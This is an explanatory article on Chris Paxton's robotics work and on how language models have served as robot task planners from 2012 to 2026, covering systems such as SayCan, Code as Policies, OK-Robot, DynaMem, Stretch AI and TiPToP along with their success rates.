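# Chris Paxton on large language models as robot task planners

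## From hand-built task plans to language models, 2012 to 2022

Chris Paxton is a robotics researcher who builds robots that carry out multi-step jobs from spoken or written commands and writes about the field in the newsletter *It Can Think!*. Paxton was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University from 2012 to 2018 and wrote the thesis *Creating Task Plans for Collaborative Robots*. It covers CoSTAR, a system that combined a user interface, perception and abstract planning to produce plans for robots that work beside people. Paxton then spent four years at NVIDIA's robotics lab in Seattle and two at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, where Paxton's work shifted to robots that could pick up and place any object in any environment. In 2024 Paxton moved to Hello Robot to lead its work on AI for robots, including the Stretch AI software. Paxton now works at Agility Robotics, which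 makes humanoid robots. In June 2026, ABC News reported in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) that the company was preparing to go public.

When Paxton began doctoral study, engineers mostly wrote robots' planning rules by hand. By 2022, several research groups were using large language models for part of this work. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word.

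### From a command to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the mug in the sink. A task planner turns that goal into an ordered list of steps: go to the table, pick up the mug, go to the sink, put down the mug. Each step calls a skill, a ready-made behaviour such as "pick up" or "go to". Low-level control quickly computes the arm and finger movements needed to carry out "pick up". Grounding connects the words to the world, so that "the mug" means the white one on the table and "the sink" means a place the robot can reach. An affordance is something the robot can do with an object from its present state. A robot holding a plate in its only hand cannot pick up the mug, even if that step makes sense in the plan.

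These parts can fail separately. For example, a robot may plan correctly but drop the mug, or grip firmly but pick up the wrong mug.

In the older approach, engineers listed each action's preconditions and effects in a formal language such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. For example, "put down" requires the hand to be holding the object and the robot to be at the destination; afterwards the object is there and the hand is empty. A search program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Task and motion planning also searches for collision-free movements, so it discards plans the arm cannot physically carry out.

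In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) credit formal representations with needing less training data, being easy to interpret and supporting formal safety guarantees. They also say that a fixed formal language limits which of a person's meanings the system can represent. Such a language can easily cover a factory bench with six known parts, but a home is much harder to cover. Each new household requires more work: somebody has to define a symbol for each kind of object, write the rules for every drawer, lid and appliance, build detectors that tell whether "the hand holds the mug" is currently true, and translate requests like "clear up after breakfast" into a goal the search program accepts.

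### Prospection: a plan learned from examples

At NVIDIA, Paxton tried learning the whole process from data. In *Prospection*, Paxton, Bisk and colleagues (2019) trained a single system to turn a typed command and camera images into arm movements, with a readable plan in between. The task was to stack one coloured cube on another, entirely in simulation.

A simple scripted controller ran 5,015 trials with a simulated two-armed ABB YuMi robot and four 3.5 cm cubes. Only the 2,370 successful trials went into the training set. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at a picture of the scene before and after each successful trial and wrote two different commands that would produce the change. The commands averaged 11 words and used 389 distinct words in all. The network learned whatever it associated with "cube" or "topmost" from this small collection, because its word representations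 started as random numbers and did not yet come from a pretrained language model.

The repeating unit of the design, which Paxton and colleagues named a DreamCell, receives the encoded command, the first view of the scene and the current view. It predicts up to five subgoals, each with a verb, the object to move towards and the object in the hand. It then predicts how the scene will look once the robot has completed a subgoal. Feeding that prediction back in place of a real camera image lets the network predict the remaining steps of the task, and a person can look at the predicted images before the arm moves. Another module converts each predicted state into a target position for the gripper and an instruction to open or close it, and an ordinary motion planner moves the arm to that position.

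To find out where errors entered, Paxton and colleagues replaced parts of the system with correct answers. A trial counted as a success if the block ended within 1.5 cm of the target in each horizontal direction and 0.5 cm vertically.

| Input | What the network had to predict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gripper positions | Nothing | 98.4% |
| Correct subgoals | Gripper positions | 90.4% |
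| Unambiguous template command | Subgoals and gripper positions | 87.8% |
| Crowd worker's command | Subgoals and gripper positions | 77.1% |

Predicting the movements lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. Predicting the plan from a clean command lowered it by under 3 more, and ordinary human phrasing by almost another 11. Much of that last drop came from commands that left something out, such as the destination. When a command did not specify which block should go underneath, the network always chose the red one, and Paxton and colleagues left handling ambiguity to future work. Blocks outside the camera's view caused the most dramatic failures. In other cases, the robot grasped a block well but still failed because small errors in arm position built up over the following steps.

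The favorable planning result deserves some caution because every task used the same five actions (align, grasp, lift, move, release), so the network mainly had to determine which block went where. The network also ran open loop in these tests, which means it fixed the five-step plan at the start and followed it to the end, whatever happened to the block.

### A pretrained language model as the policy

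Three years later, Paxton was third author on *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022), which used a pretrained model and covered a much wider set of chores. The team turned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a policy, a function that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. They wrote the goal, the past actions and the names of visible objects as text, added each object's state and coordinates as numbers, and ran the sequence through GPT-2. They then averaged the model's outputs and passed the result to a small final layer, which chose a verb and an object, such as "grab apple". Training adjusted both this layer and GPT-2's own weights.

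The chores took place in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished 3D homes. A goal might be to put two apples and a pancake in the fridge, and an agent had at most 70 steps to complete every part of it. Li and colleagues still used a classical planner to generate 20,000 demonstrations for training, giving it full information about the home and hand-written preconditions and effects for every action.

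The hardest test used unfamiliar combinations. Plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but a plate inside a fridge appeared only in the test. On these tasks Li and colleagues report a 43.6% improvement over baselines that used simpler networks. (They appear to mean percentage points, since they describe the gap between 58.2% and 47.0% as 11.2%.) That second gap is the more telling one, because it compares the pretrained GPT-2 with the same network trained from scratch:

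| Version | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Same network, no pretraining | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained, weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Pretrained, inputs averaged instead of kept in sequence | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Pretraining improved performance by 11 points on new combinations but did not improve it on familiar ones. Much of the advantage over the simpler baselines therefore came from the network's design and its handling of sequences.

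The meaning of the words contributed surprisingly little. Li and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary so that "put one fork on the table" became a string of unrelated words. After 20,000 demonstrations, success on the unfamiliar tasks was 58.8%, level with normal English. English did help when demonstrations were scarce. With only 500, the normal text scored 22.2% and the scrambled text 18.6%. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-2's weights were a useful starting point for learning sequences, but gives little support to the idea that the model was applying knowledge of kitchens from its training text. The agent also still made grounding errors, such as putting cutlets in the fridge when the goal called for salmon.

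### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

A group at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots used what a language model had read much more directly. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from the observation that a language model's advice is often sensible and useless to a robot. Told about a spilled drink, a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when the robot has none. Their system, SayCan, restricts the model to a list of skills the robot already has and picks one at a time:

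1. The language model receives the instruction and the steps taken so far. For each skill on the list it gives the probability that the skill's description, such as "pick up the sponge", comes next.
2. A value function gives the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's present state. Ahn and colleagues obtain it through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is simply the chance of success.
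3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and the robot runs the skill with the highest product.
4. The chosen step joins the text, and the process repeats until "done" wins.

The multiplication follows from a simple assumption. A skill that fails makes no progress, and a skill that succeeds makes progress to the extent that it was the right skill to use. In symbols, for instruction *i*, state *s* and skill *k*:

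P(progress | *i*, *s*, *k*) ∝ P(*k* succeeds | *s*) × P(*k* is the right step | *i*)

In a hypothetical example, a person has spilled a drink, and the robot must choose what to do. It is in the middle of the room with no sponge in view.

| Skill | Useful? (language model) | Possible now? (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
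| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that is not there. Multiplying each skill's score by its value selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot has reached a sponge, the value for "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.85, and that skill would be selected next.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Three people judged each plan and each execution, which counted as successful if at least two of them approved. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, the plan was right 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the planning rate fell only to 81%, but the completion rate fell to 60%.

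Removing the value function cut plan success in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%, and from 64% to 18% on instructions where the right step depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it already held the can. A better language model also helped. With an older one called FLAN, the system planned 70% of tasks correctly and executed 61%. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors that remained with PaLM to the language model, which often stopped after fetching the first of two items, and 35% to wrong estimates of what was possible.

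SayCan's gap between planning and execution was widest on drawer tasks. For 21 requests, such as putting a can of coke away in a drawer, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Most failures occurred because it did not open the drawer far enough or failed to close it. Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills the main bottleneck. To teach those skills, people had steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. SayCan also could not respond well when a skill failed despite a high score. To address this, Inner Monologue, a follow-up by an overlapping group, fed success checks back to the language model.

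### Code as Policies: the plan becomes a program

A list of skills has an awkward gap. "Move the can a bit to the right" is easy to say, but a SayCan-style planner can only carry it out if someone has already built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the language model write a short Python program instead. The prompt shows the model which functions exist for seeing and moving, together with a few example commands and the code that carries them out. A new command then produces new code. A program of this kind, written here for illustration, might look like this:

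```
# shift the cup right, 3 cm at a time, until it clears the plate
while position("cup").x < position("plate").x + 0.15:
    here = position("cup")
    pick_and_place("cup", here.x + 0.03, here.y)
```

The program calls a perception function (`position`) and a skill (`pick_and_place`), and uses ordinary arithmetic to define "right". The loop checks the cup's position on each pass, so it continues if a push falls short. When the model's code calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model to write it, and repeats this until every function is defined. Before running any code, the system rejects code that imports other software or tries to execute text as code.

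Liang and colleagues tested Code as Policies in simulation, with an arm, ten coloured blocks and ten bowls. They compared it with a language model that planned in plain English and with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step commands of a kind that had appeared in the prompts or the training data, Code as Policies succeeded 97.2% of the time, the English planner 86.4% and CLIPort 78.8%. With new instructions and new objects, the figures were 80.0%, 64.0% and zero. Code as Policies did worse on tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks along a diagonal. It succeeded on 89.3% of familiar cases, against CLIPort's 97.3%, and on 62.0% of unfamiliar ones, where CLIPort's success rate fell sharply. The English planner could not attempt these tasks because it had no way to produce exact coordinates.

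Letting OpenAI's strongest Codex model write missing functions raised its pass rate on 37 robot-themed programming problems from 81% to 95%. Liang and colleagues also ran the method on real robots that drew shapes, sorted toys on a table and fetched things in a kitchen, but they gave no success rates for these tasks.

Paxton co-wrote neither SayCan nor Code as Policies and is not known to have given an opinion on either by name. Code as Policies lists four papers Paxton co-wrote at NVIDIA, on arranging objects and correcting plans from language, among earlier systems that needed extra training for spatial reasoning. Its own method got that reasoning from prompting.

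### What had to work already

Each of these designs assumed a fixed set of working skills and perception that could find the named object. In *Prospection*, commands could refer only to blocks that the camera could see from the start. For the GPT-2 policy, VirtualHome supplied the name, state and coordinates of every visible object and carried out each valid action, so the agent never had to recognise objects in images or physically grasp them.

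SayCan used real cameras and arms, which makes its shortcuts easier to miss. Ahn and colleagues assumed that the robot knew where objects were, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored location. Only picking up used a learned value function. Travelling was scored by distance, and putting something down always scored 1. Every drawer skill counted as possible if the robot stood next to the drawer, which may partly explain why the plans looked so much better than the results. Cohen and colleagues make a related complaint that designers of such systems pay little attention to the hand-made vocabulary of skills, although everything else depends on it.

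Code as Policies relaxed the first assumption, since a program can combine a few movements in ways nobody prepared. It still needed those movements to work and an object detector to return the right cup. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how later coding agents added monitoring and repeated attempts, but *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck for robot control through code. The 2022 method also assumed that every instruction was feasible, and Liang and colleagues could not tell whether a program was correct before running it.

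## From the laboratory to real homes, 2023 to 2024

SayCan's robot drove to stored locations and used skills it had practised in a mock kitchen. From 2023 Paxton worked towards a robot that, without that help, could enter a home it had never seen, find an object that someone named in ordinary words, and put it somewhere else. Roboticists call this task open-vocabulary mobile manipulation (OVMM).

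The work relied on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and either answer in text or measure how well the two match. In HomeRobot, OK-Robot and DynaMem, three systems Paxton helped build, a VLM finds the object and a fixed program sets the order of the steps. Stretch AI, released in December 2024, lets a language model do some of the planning.

### HomeRobot

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) defined the OVMM task with one sentence pattern: move an object from one piece of furniture to another, such as a cup from the table to the couch. The robot starts in an unfamiliar single-floor home and receives the names of the object, the furniture it is on and the destination. Each trial has four scored stages: finding the object, picking it up, finding the destination and placing the object there.

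The program calls the same skills in the same order every time, rather than having a language model plan the task. Detic, a detector that accepts free-form object names, outlines the objects in the camera image. Yenamandra and colleagues built two versions of the finding and placing skills, one using hand-written rules and a motion planner and the other using policies trained by reinforcement learning.

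They tested both in simulated homes with objects that had not appeared in training, some from new categories. When the simulator supplied perfect object labels, the best combination of skills completed 14.8% of trials. When Detic labeled the objects instead, no combination completed more than 0.6%. The simulator also made grasping easy, since it treated "pick up" as a single command and did not model the gripper touching the object.

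The real-world tests used Stretch, Hello Robot's $25,000 one-armed wheeled robot, in a three-room apartment. The rule-based version succeeded in three of 20 trials, and the learned version in four of 20.

### How moderate success rates multiply

The learned version's four successes show how quickly errors compound. No single stage was hopeless:

| Stage | Trials that reached it | Trials that passed it | Success rate at this stage |
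|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Pick it up | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Find the destination | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Place the object | 6 | 4 | 67% |

A trial succeeds only if every stage does, so the rates multiply:

0.70 × 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.20

A robot that got each of a job's four stages right about two times in three finished one job in five. At 90% per stage it would finish 66% of jobs, and it would need about 97% per stage to finish 90%. Moving five objects takes 20 stages, so at 90% per stage the robot would complete the whole chore only 12% of the time.

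Retrying makes a job much more likely to succeed. Suppose each stage works two times in three and the robot may try each one twice. Both attempts fail with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so each stage now works 8 times in 9, and the four-stage job succeeds 62% of the time instead of 20%. This assumes that the robot detects the failure, that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that the failed attempt did no damage. These assumptions often don't hold for real robots. A mug that the gripper has knocked to the floor is harder to pick up, and a detector that mistakes a doll for a cup will probably do so again.

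### What the competition teams changed

Paxton also helped run a competition on this task at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*. Sixty-one teams competed in simulation, and only seven beat the organisers' baselines. Of the 250 final test episodes, the better baseline succeeded in two (0.8%), the runner-up in eight (3.2%) and the winner, UniTeam, in 27 (10.8%).

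UniTeam trained nothing of its own and kept the same Detic detector as the baseline. Much of its work went into fixing mistakes that the baseline kept repeating. The baseline ran each skill only once, whereas UniTeam's program checked whether a step had worked and, if not, tried again or went back to an earlier step. It used a higher confidence threshold for accepting a piece of furniture as the destination than for accepting an object. It also ignored any "table" at floor level, because Detic sometimes labelled the floor as a table. After a collision, it marked the obstacle on its map so that the robot would not attempt the same movement again.

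Yenamandra and colleagues name perception and error recovery as the main problems. They found that reinforcement learning did not save engineering effort, because teams struggled to tune the rewards. Several teams said, though, that they had run out of time to make learning work. The paper suggests that VLMs could eventually decide when and how to retry, replacing hand-written rules.

The real-robot round provides much less evidence, because each team got three runs. UniTeam succeeded once and the other two finalists never did. The organisers' learned baseline, which had scored zero in the simulated final, succeeded twice. Yenamandra and colleagues take UniTeam's one success as a sign that simulation predicted real performance, but the baseline's result suggests the opposite, and three runs are too few to settle the question.

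### OK-Robot

Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, took the task into people's homes. Paxton was a co-author, with a team mostly from New York University. They trained no new models and instead connected existing ones on a Stretch robot. A request has the form "pick up A from B and drop it on C", and the system handles it as follows:

1. **Scan.** A person films the room with an iPhone, which records depth and camera position along with the picture. This takes under a minute.
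2. **Map.** A detector finds objects in each frame. CLIP, a VLM, turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what it looks like. The software stores these vectors in a 3D grid of 5 cm cells.
3. **Query.** CLIP turns the words "blue mug" into a vector as well, and the software picks the cell whose vector matches best.
4. **Navigation.** The robot looks for a place to stand that is within arm's reach of the object but leaves room for the gripper and keeps clear of obstacles. A standard path search then takes it there.
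5. **Grasp.** AnyGrasp, a pretrained grasping model, proposes ways to grip everything in view. A second model outlines the mug, and the software discards all grasps that fall outside the outline.
6. **Drop.** The robot finds the destination in the same way, holds the object about 20 cm above it and opens the gripper.

Step 3 selects the cell *v* with the largest dot product *f*ᵥ · *q*, where *q* is the vector for the request and *f*ᵥ is the vector stored in the cell. Some cell always has the largest value, so the map returns a location even when the room contains no blue mug.

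The steps form a fixed chain with no error detection, and no language model plans them. The team used GPT-4V, OpenAI's language model with image input, only to word the test requests consistently.

Across 171 trials in ten New York homes, OK-Robot completed 58.5% of requests in rooms as the team found them. After the team cleared clutter, it completed 82.4%. The clean-up changed more than the clutter, though. Liu and colleagues also dropped objects with ambiguous names, moved others to places the robot could reach, and excluded items that were too large, slippery or see-through. Failures fell in both finding and handling:

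| Where the attempt failed | Room as found | First clean-up | Second clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or reaching the object | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Picking it up | 25% | 16% | 13% |

Across all three conditions, the most common cause of failure was retrieving the wrong object from the map, which happened in 9.3% of trials. Unsuitable grasps accounted for 8.0% and hardware problems for 7.5%, and many rarer causes made up the rest. Some retrieval failures depended on small differences in wording. "Grey eye glass box" failed where "grey eyeglass box" worked, and the map returned the right can for "metallic golden beverage can" but not for "orange soda can". Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the user to confirm the object before setting off. The gripper could not pick up books or chocolate bars because its two fingers could not get under flat objects, and the arm could lift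 only 1 kg when fully extended.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as nearly 1.8 times the performance of earlier work. That ratio appears to come from comparing their 58.5% with UniTeam's 33%, which was one success in three runs in a different apartment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, although the 58.5% success rate across ten homes is strong evidence by itself.

### DynaMem

OK-Robot didn't update its map after the scan, so if someone moved the mug from the table to the counter, the robot still drove to the table. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed map with one that the robot builds and corrects as it drives. Paxton, by then at Hello Robot, was again a co-author.

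Each occupied cell of the DynaMem map stores a VLM vector, the time the camera last saw that spot and a reference to the latest image that shows it. New observations add cells or update old ones. To remove an object that has gone, the software looks for cells that ought to be blocking the camera's view. Say the map has a mug 1.2 metres away, and the camera now measures 1.6 metres in exactly that direction. The camera is seeing through the place where the mug should be, so the mug has moved. If *d* is the distance to a stored cell and *D* the depth the camera now measures at that point in the image, the software deletes the cell when

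0 < *d* < min(2 m, *D*)

apart from a small tolerance. The 2-metre limit is there because depth readings get noisy further away.

DynaMem can also report that it has not found something. After the map proposes a location, the software retrieves the latest image of that spot and runs an object detector on it. If the detector does not find the mug, the robot explores. In a second version, a multimodal language model such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives up to 60 recent images and returns the number of the last one that shows the object, or "None". The model has no other role. DynaMem keeps OK-Robot's order of steps, although the robot now pauses roughly every metre to rescan the room and replan its route.

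Liu and colleagues tested DynaMem in three rooms, rearranging each one three times and making 30 requests in total. Both versions succeeded 70% of the time, against 30% for OK-Robot, which uses a static map. OK-Robot failed to find a moved object in 53.3% of its trials, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem.

An offline test of object finding, with no moving robot, gives a better idea of which changes mattered. The version that searches VLM vectors scored 70.6%. The score fell only to 67.8% when it could add cells but never remove them, but it fell to 59.2% when the detector didn't double-check the match. Much of the benefit therefore came from that check. The two search methods made different mistakes. The vector search sometimes returned a blue bowl for a red one, and the language model missed objects outside its 60 images. Combining the methods raised the score to 74.5%, while people averaged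 81.9% on the same test.

In two New York apartments, the combined version completed 9 of 17 requests. Four of the eight failures came from navigation, three from manipulation and one from placing the object. Conditions were harder than in the laboratory rooms, and 17 trials are too few to say whether DynaMem's success rate in homes is higher than OK-Robot's 58.5%.

### Stretch AI

In December 2024, Hello Robot released Stretch AI, a free, open-source toolkit that Paxton had worked on for several months. The announcement on Hello Robot's user forum, *Introducing Stretch AI!*, gives "Hey Stretch, pick up the toy and place it in the bin" as an example command.

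Speech recognition first turns the spoken command into text, or the user can type it. The text goes to a language model, which may be an open one such as Qwen or one of OpenAI's. The model translates the request into calls to functions that the robot already has. In simplified form, its output might be:

```
say("I'll put the toy in the bin.")
pickup("toy")
place("bin")
```

Ordinary robot software takes over from there. The robot drives around building a 3D map, and the software searches the map for something that matches "toy". The robot then approaches the toy, grasps it, carries it to the bin and lets go. Stretch has no powerful graphics processor, so most of the heavy computation runs on a separate computer that controls the robot over a wireless network.

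The language model does very little planning here. It chooses which functions to call, in what order and with which words, much as SayCan's model chose from a list of skills, but it does not choose the route or the grip. For a command this simple, a program that looked for the words after "pick up" and "in the" would produce the same two steps. A language model is more useful when people phrase requests loosely, as in Paxton's example of telling the robot to clean up the floor. The range of tasks was also narrow. Hello Robot's product page, *Introducing Stretch AI*, describes the agent as picking up objects from the floor and placing them in nearby baskets and boxes.

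If the toy lands beside the bin, the software may not detect the miss. In *Struggle with startup with stretch robot*, a thread on the company's forum, Mallak_Alqaisi asked about the message "Success detection not implemented", which appeared after the pick-and-place demo. A support reply explained that the task had finished normally and that Stretch does not automatically check the result after placing an object. Without that check, the language model gets no signal to plan again. Developers could still use DynaMem within Stretch AI to handle objects that move before the robot reaches them.

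At release, Paxton called Stretch AI research code, not a product, and warned that it would not always work and probably had bugs. He had wanted to build something like it since leaving NVIDIA about two and a half years earlier. *Hello Robot's Stretch AI toolkit explores embodied intelligence* (Oitzman, 2024) quotes a more optimistic statement from Paxton that the field was heading towards robots that "can perform complex, multi-step tasks in homes". In the same article, Hello Robot's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, said it was still uncommon to see such robots working in real homes with real people.

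### A system that checks its own work

A Beijing group that did not include Paxton had already built a robot, COME-robot, that could respond to failed steps. *Closed-Loop Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4V* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, in which the language model plans throughout the task. COME-robot runs in a closed loop, meaning it checks the result of each step and changes the plan when a step has failed.

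GPT-4V writes a few lines of Python that call functions for exploring, navigating, grasping and placing. The robot runs them and returns the results, including any error messages. After each grasp, GPT-4V compares wrist camera pictures from before and after to judge whether the gripper is holding the object. If it is not, the robot tries another grip. If the object has moved, the robot searches the area again, and if it cannot reach the object from where it stands, it drives to a different position. GPT-4V also bases choices on what the robot finds. When asked to put all the cups on one table, it found one cup on the first table and two on the second, so it moved the single cup.

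Zhi and colleagues compared COME-robot with Code as Policies, to which they added the same exploration and navigation functions:

| Tasks | Code as Policies, extended | COME-robot |
|---|---|---|
| Four mobile tasks in a bedroom, 5 trials each | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Four tabletop tasks, 10 trials each | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The gains are large, 35 percentage points on the mobile tasks and 27.5 on the tabletop tasks, though five trials per task leave the individual task scores very uncertain. COME-robot also inspected objects more closely before choosing one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrying. The recovery counts are more direct evidence of that effect. Zhi and colleagues recorded 52 failures, of which 14 ended the task outright. The system replanned after the other 38 and recovered from 31 of them.

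Eight of the 52 failures were faulty function calls by GPT-4V, such as trying to put down an object the robot was not holding, and error messages helped it correct five of them. Another 24 were failed grasps, and the robot recovered from 17. Zhi and colleagues attribute the failed grasps mainly to the robot parking at the corner of a table or close to a wall, where the arm had too little room to move.

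## Coding agents and direct control by language models, 2025 to 2026

COME-robot's language model wrote the plan, compared the photographs and decided when to try again, but it never moved the arm. Other software did that, as it had in SayCan and Stretch AI. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried other ways of dividing the work. Some had the language model state only the goal, and others let it steer the robot itself. For "put the mug in the sink", the options look roughly like this:

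| What the language model produces | Example | What turns it into movement |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The mug is in the sink | A search program that finds the steps and a collision-free path |
| Calls to skills | Pick up the mug, go to the sink | Ready-made skills |
| A program | A loop that moves the gripper until it is above the mug | The perception and control functions that the program calls |
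| Movements | 2 cm forward, 1 cm down, close the gripper | The robot's motor controllers |

The main alternative to all four is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. A VLA learns from recordings of robots at work, while a general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra learns mostly from text, images and code.

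### Paxton on planners, agents and VLAs

Paxton has not said which approach is best. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post in *It Can Think!*, Paxton compares three public rankings of robot control systems. VLAs dominate RoboLab-120, which NVIDIA staff run in simulation. VLAs and "world action models", which predict how the scene will change as well as how to move, share the top of RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of systems on a real arm. The third ranking, MolmoSpaces, is also run in simulation, but it covers a wider range of tasks and can include robots that drive around. There Paxton points to hybrid methods, especially TiPToP, which combines task and motion planning with pretrained models.

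Paxton concludes that "there are no clear winners who just dominate all available benchmarks". π0.5, an older VLA, has kept its place unusually well, which Paxton attributes partly to its tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data. If so, a high rank partly reflects who collected the most data, not only which design is best. Another problem with the rankings is that some RoboArena teams volunteered to judge other systems and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The site now flags entries with few results.

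Paxton also thinks researchers have shifted their attention away from HomeRobot's goal of fetching any object and putting it anywhere in a home. They now concentrate on dexterity and specific tasks, and Paxton says they are still "fairly bad" at the general task.

Paxton says in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (28 August 2026) that a modern coding agent will complete a great many tasks if a person tells it clearly what to do. Robots are harder to instruct because a sentence leaves out so much of a physical job, so Paxton prefers to show them an example.

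An episode of RoboPapers, the podcast Paxton co-hosts, gives another reason to keep language skills and motor skills apart. The guests, Jianke Zhang and Yanjiang Guo, discussed *VLM4VLA*, their study of how the choice of vision-language model (VLM) affects a VLA built on it. Zhang and Guo found that when VLMs were then trained on robot data, better performance on tasks such as answering questions did not lead to better control. A model may still need to understand the scene, but a high score for describing objects is poor evidence that the finished system will pick them up.

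In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, Paxton explains that a good policy has to compensate for small errors in predicted movements, which build up and lead to different outcomes, and recover when part of a task fails. A recording of another robot cannot test this, because it does not change when the system under test makes a different move. By 4 December 2026, Paxton (2026) was writing that models were "getting much better", although it was still hard to get a good signal about what was working.

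### Agents that call existing robot software

The most cautious of the new designs keeps the old division of labour and adds a more capable agent on top. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes one such system, which its designers ran on physical robots. A planner and an executor translate a goal in ordinary language into a series of calls to the robot's existing software, which handles everything geometric, including perception, mapping, locating the robot, and planning grasps and movements. The language model receives no raw geometry, only a structured snapshot of the current state and a set of basic skills whose details it can fill in, such as which object to pick up.

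The prompt also lists what each object allows the robot to do, how to check whether something has happened, and what to try after a failure. After a failed grasp, for example, the model receives a new snapshot and can choose a different next step, much as COME-robot did.

The paper's subtitle is "Flexible but still Fragile", and the design explains part of the fragility. The robot sees only some of its surroundings and its skills fail intermittently, so a snapshot can be out of date or wrong. If the snapshot lists a mug as in the hand when it is on the floor, every later step may be reasonable given that information but useless in practice. Better reasoning helps only when the snapshot contains some sign of the mistake, and such mistakes have more time to accumulate during long jobs.

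### Programs with fewer ready-made parts

The original Code as Policies depended on functions that engineers had prepared. CaP-X, a 2026 framework for testing coding models on robot manipulation, tests how much of its success came from those functions by giving models the same kinds of task with more or less help. A model that has a high-level grasping function can grasp a mug with one line of code. Without that function, it has to write code that finds the mug's outline in the image, converts those pixels into a position in space, picks an angle for the gripper and moves the arm there. A mistake at any step can ruin the grasp.

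Models performed worse as the testers took away the human-designed building blocks. This supports Cohen and colleagues' complaint that designers pay too little attention to the vocabulary of skills.

The CaP-X team then built CaP-Agent0, an agent framework that needs no additional training. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the results and revises the program over several rounds. The 2022 method did not revise its programs this way. CaP-Agent0 also gets a description of what changed between camera images, saves working functions for later use, and draws on several candidate solutions instead of one. These additions recovered much of the lost performance, and the team reports human-level reliability on several tasks. The earlier weakness at low-level programming was therefore partly due to a lack of feedback rather than skill.

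This approach is attractive mostly because robot data is expensive. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis that covers coding agents, points out that language and vision models improve through huge datasets and increasingly through tools, feedback and extra computation at the time of use. Robots do not yet benefit in the same way, but a coding agent can use the tools, feedback and computation without waiting for the datasets.

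A language model can also write the software that trains a different controller. In WIRED's *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body*, a reporter describes giving an AI agent a real robot arm, which the agent configured and used to grab things slowly. The agent then trained another model to pick up and place particular objects. This is one person's account of one arm, but it suggests that it is sensible to have a slow, clever model do the engineering once and a faster model control the robot.

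### TiPToP: state the goal and search for the steps

TiPToP relies less on language models. A VLM uses an image of the scene to turn the instruction into a formal goal, such as "the mug is in the sink". A task and motion planner then searches for actions and movements that achieve it. If a box blocks the mug, the planner can find a plan that moves the box first, even though the instruction doesn't mention the box. A language model that writes the plan directly has to infer this step from the image.

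Paxton's field used a similar arrangement before language models, but engineers had to do the laborious work of translating each request into a goal the search program would accept. The VLM now does that, though engineers still have to supply the rules for each type of action.

TiPToP compares its system with a version of the VLA π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations on the same kind of robot. The system used no robot training data, but it matched or outperformed π0.5 on a set of tabletop tasks in simulation and the real world. This is good evidence for using search when the difficulty lies in the order of the steps. It is weaker evidence for tasks like folding a towel or pushing a plug into a socket, which are hard to describe as a short list of actions with known effects.

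### A low point in 2025

Language models can plan poorly even when they have fewer details to control. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The models had to find the right package, move through the building, and check that the person had taken the butter, but they did not have to control an arm or balance a body. The best model scored 40%, against an average of 95% for people. The models struggled most with planning routes over several steps and understanding the people involved.

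Language models did badly on Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench*, even though the test removed most of the movement. The usual view at the time was that the models could handle planning but would fail at movement.

### Isola's case for robot-use agents

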